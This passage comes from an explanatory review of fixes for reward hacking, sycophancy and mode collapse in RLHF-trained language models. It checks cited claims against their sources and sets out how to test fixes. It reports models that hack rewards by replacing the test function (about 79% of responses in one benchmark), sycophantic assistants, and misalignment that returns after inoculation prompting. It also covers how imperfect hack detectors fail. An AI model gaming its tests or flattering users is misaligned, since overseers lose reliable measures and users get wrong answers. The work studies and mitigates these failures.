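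| *Mitigations for Reward Hacking* | A different fine-tuning seed "is sufficient to produce diverse ensemble members" | Unnamed "research"; the method matches Coste and colleagues | Different seeds helped with synthetic labels; with human labels, different pretraining gave more diverse members and better results | Scope dropped |
| Lambert | Lists ensembles under "potential mitigations" | Coste and colleagues | Ensembles reduced overoptimization with synthetic labels | Faithful |
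| Wang and colleagues | Rubrics and other detailed rewards "systematically" narrow the loopholes | None in that sentence; the discussion before it cites *Rubrics as Rewards* and others | *Rubrics as Rewards* reports relative gains of up to 7% on science questions | Scope dropped |
| Cheng | Claude "exhibits less sycophancy than models trained primarily with preference-based RLHF" | Sharma and colleagues | All five assistants were sycophantic; the study did not compare training methods | Unsupported |
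| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | "there has not been extensive research on mitigation methods" for sycophancy | Individual studies, including one on training models to resist persuasion | That training made models less likely to abandon correct answers | Faithful |
| Juneja and colleagues | KL and entropy regularization "prevent mode collapse" | Their own theorem | Every response keeps a probability above zero | Caveat dropped |
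| *Diverse Preference Optimization* | Despite the KL penalty, RLHF "substantially decreases the diversity of language model outputs" | Kirk and colleagues, among others | PPO with a KL penalty made summaries of the same post more alike | Faithful |
| *Creativity Has Left the Chat* | PPO uses clipping and KL-based early stopping "to mitigate mode collapse" | None | PPO, which clips its updates, still reduced variety in the runs by Kirk and colleagues | Unsupported |

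RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training a policy against a reward model fitted to human preferences.

The faithful passages have limits too. *Diverse Preference Optimization* correctly adds that collapse can still occur "depending on β", but Kirk and colleagues found a clear loss of diversity only in summaries. The remark about sycophancy research was fair in February 2025, but it would be wrong to repeat it now because many of the studies described earlier have appeared since.

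### Must a loophole fool every reward model?

*Addressing Reward Hacking* states that an exploit "would need to work across multiple independently trained models". That is true if the reward is the minimum of the models' scores, but not if it is the mean, because one model's large error can inflate the mean.

The claim also depends on the word "independently". The course page suggests training the reward models on different subsets of the data, from different initial weights, or with slightly different architectures. None of these rules out the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues warn about in their abstract. The page names the computation required as the primary drawback and does not mention shared errors.

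*Mitigations for Reward Hacking* gives a formula for "uncertainty-weighted optimization" that differs from the original, and a developer could copy it straight into code. The tutorial subtracts λ times the standard deviation from the mean, whereas Coste and colleagues, who used that name, subtracted λ times the variance. With λ = 0.5, the overrated response in the invented example from the section on ensembles would score 0.25 under the tutorial's formula and −0.61 under the original.

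Both pages word their claims about the KL penalty more carefully. The course page warns that the penalty does not inherently stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, and the tutorial says it slows reward hacking without eliminating it. Readers therefore have to check each claim individually, because a page that is reliable about one fix can still describe another carelessly.

### Constitutional AI and Claude's sycophancy

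Cheng argues that models learn more reliably from what is wrong with a response than from which of two responses people prefer. On this account, preferences are hard to specify fully, so a model picks up surface features that go with them, such as agreement with the user, while prohibitions are separate and easier to check. Cheng treats Constitutional AI as mainly a set of prohibitions and presents Claude's lower sycophancy as an observation the theory explains.

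The study cited for that observation, by Sharma and colleagues, reported no such finding. Both Claude models in the study were sycophantic, and GPT-4 resisted users' wrong suggestions better than either. The study also had no comparison group trained without human preferences, since developers had used human feedback to fine-tune all five assistants.

The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that newer Claude models may well be less sycophantic than most. Cheng could cite that result as evidence that models differ, but not as evidence of why they differ.

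The mistake matters more here than it would in a paper with its own experiments, because Cheng's is a position paper and relies on the results it cites. Without this result, the section on Constitutional AI describes a way the method might reduce sycophancy but gives no evidence that it does.

Two smaller details might have made a careful reader suspicious. In Cheng's introduction, annotators prefer sycophantic responses to correct ones "at non-trivial rates", which is close to the original wording, but later in the paper this becomes "significant rates". The reference list also credits *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to Shapira, Levy, Alavi and others, although Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia wrote it. This error doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the other references.

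### A theorem with too strong a heading

Juneja and colleagues train one model to write wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to detect them. They want the first model to keep producing different kinds of errors, so they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. In an appendix, they argue mathematically that these terms prevent mode collapse.

The claim gets stronger from the theorem to the corollary to the appendix heading. The theorem proves only that the best policy gives every response some probability, provided the reference model does. The corollary, named "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", adds that the policy cannot become deterministic or "low-support", meaning it cannot rule out most responses completely. The appendix heading omits the technical term and is worded as a guarantee that mode collapse will not happen. But a response can keep some probability and still never appear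 in practice.

Juneja and colleagues give the missing caveat just below the corollary, where they remark that the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as the penalty's weight approaches zero. This concentration is what most people mean by mode collapse.

In their experiments, removing the entropy term lowered average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 80.9%. This suggests that the term is useful in their system, but accuracy does not measure how varied the generated errors were.

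The mathematics in the appendix is consistent with *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, although the appendix seems to contradict that paper. The appendix is about whether any probability reaches zero, while the paper is about where most of the probability goes, which matters more to a developer who wants varied output.

### "Mysteries of mode collapse"

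*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a widely discussed forum post, shows how a claim can persist after the evidence for it no longer holds. A researcher who posts as janus wrote it while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and originally titled it "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF".

The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the earlier base model davinci. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same noncommittal answer each time, often with more than 99% probability on individual tokens. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

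Then janus learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a commenter cites OpenAI's description of the actual method, supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The explanation in the title was therefore wrong, though the observations still held.

In an unusually open correction, janus recalled describing the model's behaviour as "due to RLHF" to dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting, and apologised for helping to spread the error. The post got a new title and a notice at the top, but the body of *Mysteries of mode collapse* still attributes the behaviour to RLHF, and janus asks readers to substitute "mystery method" in their heads. Someone who follows a link to the middle of the post could easily miss the correction.

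People kept citing the post after it was corrected. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (February 2023) cites it and describes mode collapse in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning as "pretty well-understood". A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, objects that the connection between RLHF and mode collapse "has stuck". It tried some of the original prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the trained models.

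That follow-up needed correcting too, after commenters pointed out that it had first used the wrong base model for comparison. One also objected that the randomness of the next token is a poor measure of variety, because a model's wording can vary a lot while every story still ends at a wedding party. The same commenter suggested that janus might be "right for the wrong reasons", having found text-davinci-003's poems much more uniform than those of text-davinci-002.

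Later research supports part of that view. Kirk and colleagues found that PPO made summaries more alike. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) claims that reinforcement learning contributes to mode collapse and cites studies that measured diversity, which are better evidence than the post. The correction still matters because a developer who blamed RLHF alone might skip reinforcement learning and expect varied output, but supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety from one of the Olmo 3 models.

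The corrected account doesn't settle whether RLHF influenced text-davinci-002. Another commenter reported asking Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, where the top-rated outputs had come from, and being told they came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their habits by imitating their outputs.

### Checking a cited claim in a few minutes

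These steps go from the quickest check to the slowest, and many weak claims fail early.

1. Find the work cited for that exact sentence. If there is none, treat the sentence as the writer's opinion until you find a study. If there are several, open one that ran an experiment. Sinha and colleagues write that collapse is "commonly mitigated through strong KL regularization" and cite two papers. In the next sentence, they cite both again, in a group of four, for explanations of the failure that include "excessive KL pressure". The passage does not make clear which paper supports which view. "Commonly mitigated" may also mean only that developers often try the penalty.
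2. Read the abstract and look for both the fix and the failure. The abstract by Sharma and colleagues reports that five assistants "consistently exhibit sycophancy" and does not mention a benefit from Constitutional AI, which is enough to cast doubt on Cheng's claim.
3. Search the full text for the name of the fix and find the result that compares training with it and without it. A paper may use a fix without testing it, or test it only on a different failure.
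4. Compare the wording with the result. Watch for "reduces" turning into "prevents", and for missing details about the task, the size of the model or who supplied the labels. With a theorem, read the conclusion and any remarks after it rather than the title.
5. Look for corrections. On a web page, start at the top and then read the comments. For a paper, open the latest version and search for later work that cites it.

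A claim that fails at the second or third step needs a different citation, to a study that tested the fix directly. The claim may still be true, as the history of the Conjecture post shows.

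## How to test a fix on your own training run

A fix that worked in a published study may do nothing for a different model, reward or set of prompts. The questions for judging a published study apply to a developer's own experiment too, and most of them need answers before training starts. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down what counts as a failure, how to measure it and how much quality you would give up to avoid it.
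2. Train a baseline that shows the failure and, where possible, another in which the failure cannot occur.
3. Add one fix at a time and keep everything else the same.
4. Combine the fixes that worked, then remove each in turn.
5. Evaluate every policy with a measure that played no part in training.
6. Report the failure rate of every run, the quality lost and the compute spent.

Aria Wong's benchmark *Steering RL Training* (2025) is a good template for designing your test. It compares ways to stop Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, from hacking its reward on programming problems, and its code is public.

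### Define the failure first

In the benchmark, a loophole let the model earn full reward by replacing the function that tested its solution. A response counted as a hack if it passed the model's own test function but failed the real tests. Responses that replaced the function and also solved the problem were counted separately. After training with no fix, about 79% of responses were hacks, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function. Someone who chose the definition of a hack afterwards could have reported a hack rate of either 79% or 93%.

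*SimHack* (2026) also gives each response exactly one label (hack, correct or other) and measures the starting rate of each label on up to 1,024 responses per prompt before any reinforcement learning. A definition of sycophancy should state which user claims are false and what counts as agreeing with them. A definition of mode collapse should specify the number of responses per prompt and a measure of their content.

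Naming the main comparison in advance also helps. If no fix works, twenty comparisons at the 5% level will still produce one false positive on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this across all the comparisons, not only the ones a researcher chooses to report.

### Train two baselines

The first baseline shows that there is a problem to fix, which a developer can't assume. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes building about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless they were explicitly asked to look for hacks. In runs without that request, almost any fix would have appeared to work.

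The second baseline uses the same training with the loophole closed. It shows how much the model would have learned without exploiting the loophole, so it sets the standard for quality.

| Qwen3-4B | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.09% |
| Trained without the loophole | About 0% |
| Trained with the loophole, no fix | About 79% |
| Loophole, penalty for hacks, perfect detection | About 0% |
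| Loophole, hacks left out of training, perfect detection | 0.9% |
| Loophole, penalty for hacks, 90% accurate detection | 15% |

The same design works for sycophancy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model to answer patients' questions. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Training without the half point gives the second baseline. Mode collapse has no comparable reward term to remove, so the model before preference training is usually the best reference for variety.

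### Change one thing at a time

The benchmark used three models per condition, each trained with a different random seed. One set of fixes used a detector to flag responses that looked like hacks, and the training code either penalized those responses or left them out of the update. To see how much the detector's accuracy mattered, Wong took perfect labels and flipped some at random.

With perfect detection, both methods nearly eliminated hacking, and the models solved more problems than the baseline trained without the loophole. Less accurate detectors still suppressed hacking in many runs, but the models became worse at coding, probably because the penalty also fell on honest solutions.

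The size of the penalty matters as well. A response earned 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3. If the detector misses one hack in ten, a hack earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

while an honest but wrong solution earns 0.5. Training can therefore still favour hacking. A penalty of 4 would lower the average for a hack to −0.1, but would also punish wrongly flagged solutions more heavily. A developer can do this calculation before spending anything on training.

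Wong, Engels and Nanda later ran ten seeds per condition and trained for longer. They trained their first detectors on other kinds of data, and most runs with a simple penalty still ended in hacking. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work, so a developer should keep checking the detector against trusted labels throughout the run.

*Countdown-Code* also found that penalties reduced hacking, so the claim that penalising hacks works counts as "shown in several settings" when the hacks are detected accurately. The evidence is "mixed" for imperfect detectors.

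### Inoculation prompting

With inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards, hoping the model will learn to misbehave only when told to. This method does not require a detector for the behaviour.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in supervised fine-tuning on four kinds of flawed data. In one test, they trained a model on code that passed the visible test case by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that case, the model later hacked less and solved more problems. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use does not by itself explain the benefit.

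The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of this behaviour tended to work better later, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method failed in the fifth case, where the model did not follow instructions well enough before training.

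Results in reinforcement learning vary more. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave modest protection on average, but the model rarely hacked in some runs and learned the hack almost completely in others. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* found that two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the instruction was removed.

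Certain prompts may also bring the behaviour back after inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples with inoculation prompts. The models passed the standard tests, but harmful behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own responses, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced this effect but did not remove it.

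Inoculation has been shown to reduce a learned failure on ordinary prompts in several supervised fine-tuning settings, but the evidence for reinforcement learning is mixed. A developer who tries it should test the model with no instruction, with the training instruction, and with similar harmless instructions.

### How many test prompts?

To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂, each condition needs about

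n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent prompts. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Telling a 15% failure rate from a 10% rate takes about 680 prompts per condition. Telling 15% from 5% takes only about 140.

Several responses to one prompt provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. The benchmark drew ten responses to each of 113 test problems, for a total of 1,130. If responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information as 205 independent responses. If a developer can't add both, it is therefore better to add prompts than more responses per prompt.

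### How many training runs?

With 680 prompts, a developer can tell whether two particular trained models differ. Whether the fix caused the difference is a separate matter, because two models trained in the same way can also differ. If R is the number of runs and P the number of prompts, the variance of a condition's average failure rate is roughly

(variance between runs) / R + (variance between prompts) / (R × P).

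Using more test prompts shrinks only the second term. In the benchmark, the penalty with 90% accurate detection left an average hacking rate of 15% across three runs, but only one of them had learned to hack. If the other two were near zero, that run hacked about 45% of the time. With a million more test prompts, we could measure the 45% more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how likely the next training run would be to learn to hack.

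When no run fails, the true failure rate could still be high. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

| Training runs, none of which failed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

If the true failure rate is 63%, each run has a 37% chance of succeeding, so all three would succeed about 5% of the time. A comparison with the baseline is only a little more informative. With three runs on each side and three failures in total, all the failures would fall on the baseline side by chance one time in 20. With five runs on each side and five failures, that would happen one time in 252.

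Gradual changes in quality also take many runs to detect. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, Verma calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per condition, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. It also takes more than a few runs to measure this variation well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The variation was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested.

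Repeating a run with only the seed changed may understate how much results vary. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and much of the rest came from the batch of training data used. Repeated runs should therefore use fresh samples of the training data where possible. The same experiments had two typical outcomes, and the second became clear only with the tenth seed.

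Few developers can afford ten training runs for every condition. A reasonable compromise is to train three models per condition, drop the fixes that clearly fail, and spend the remaining budget on more runs of the baseline and the best candidate. The final comparison should use only the new runs, because the candidate was chosen for its good results in the first three, and those were probably partly luck.

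### Test combinations

Fixes can depend on one another. Coste and colleagues needed both a cautious ensemble and a small KL penalty to prevent a late fall in quality during PPO. A developer who tested each fix only on its own might have rejected both.

Testing every combination of four fixes takes 16 conditions, including a baseline with no fix. A smaller plan uses ten: the baseline, each fix alone, all four together, and all four minus each one in turn. Removing one fix at a time shows which fixes the combination needs.

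Wong and colleagues tested their improved designs by removing parts of them. In the medical task, easier training problems, a more sensitive detector and a better way of applying it each helped, and together they reduced sycophancy to about the level of the baseline without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, two of the changes slightly weakened one version of the fix. Easier problems also helped without a detector in the coding task, where 60% of runs on the easy set learned to hack, compared with all runs on the hard set.

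### Evaluate with something new

A detector used to penalise hacks during training can't also be used to measure whether the fix worked. The benchmark identified hacks with the full set of real tests, and renamed the test function during evaluation in case the model had only memorised the original name. It measured coding ability separately, on problems without the loophole.

Some evaluation prompts should resemble the training data, or a failure may go undetected. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave harmful answers to under 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answer like code.

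Testing the reward model alone is not enough either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed set of responses cannot show whether correcting one bias will lead a policy to exploit another. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model, with best-of-n or a short training run, then measuring length, expressed confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

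### Signs that the fix has only moved the problem

- Answers become longer, or acquire a fixed opening or layout. Tracking the average length and the most common first lines will reveal this.
- Answers become shorter but less accurate. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, average responses fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the model sounded more confident, but its accuracy on open trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.
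- The model disagrees with users who are right or ignores good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, it gave up correct answers less often, by 33 percentage points, but also corrected its mistakes less often when shown evidence, by about 50 points.
- The model criticises people who did nothing wrong. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a score for excessive criticism next to every sycophancy score.
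- The wording varies but the content does not. Reading ten responses to one prompt and noting the main idea of each is a quick check.
- A new exploit replaces the old one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model to reject the exploits found so far, but in the next run the reward again kept rising after quality had begun to fall.

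The test by Ma and colleagues is easy to copy. The model first answers a set of questions without any pressure. Where it is right, the tester objects without giving a reason and counts how often the model abandons its answer. Where it is wrong, the tester supplies a reference note with the correct information and counts how often the model changes its answer. A good fix lowers the first rate without changing the second.

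### Report the costs

A report should list the failure rate and quality score of every run, including runs that collapsed, because an average failure rate of 15% could come from three mediocre models or from one bad model and two good ones. The quality lost is the difference in quality score between the policy with the fix and the baseline in which the failure could not occur. If there is no such baseline, the report should compare the fixed policy's quality with that of the model before training and that of the unfixed policy.

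The compute figure should include the detector or judge, any extra labels, and the runs used to tune the fix. Each basic run in the benchmark took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Runs that also recorded the model's internal activations cost about $60 each, so ten such runs with a fix and ten without would cost about $1,200. The whole project cost $7,909 in rented GPUs and calls to the judge model, according to its Manifund funding page, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*. An outside user says on that page that the results replicate.
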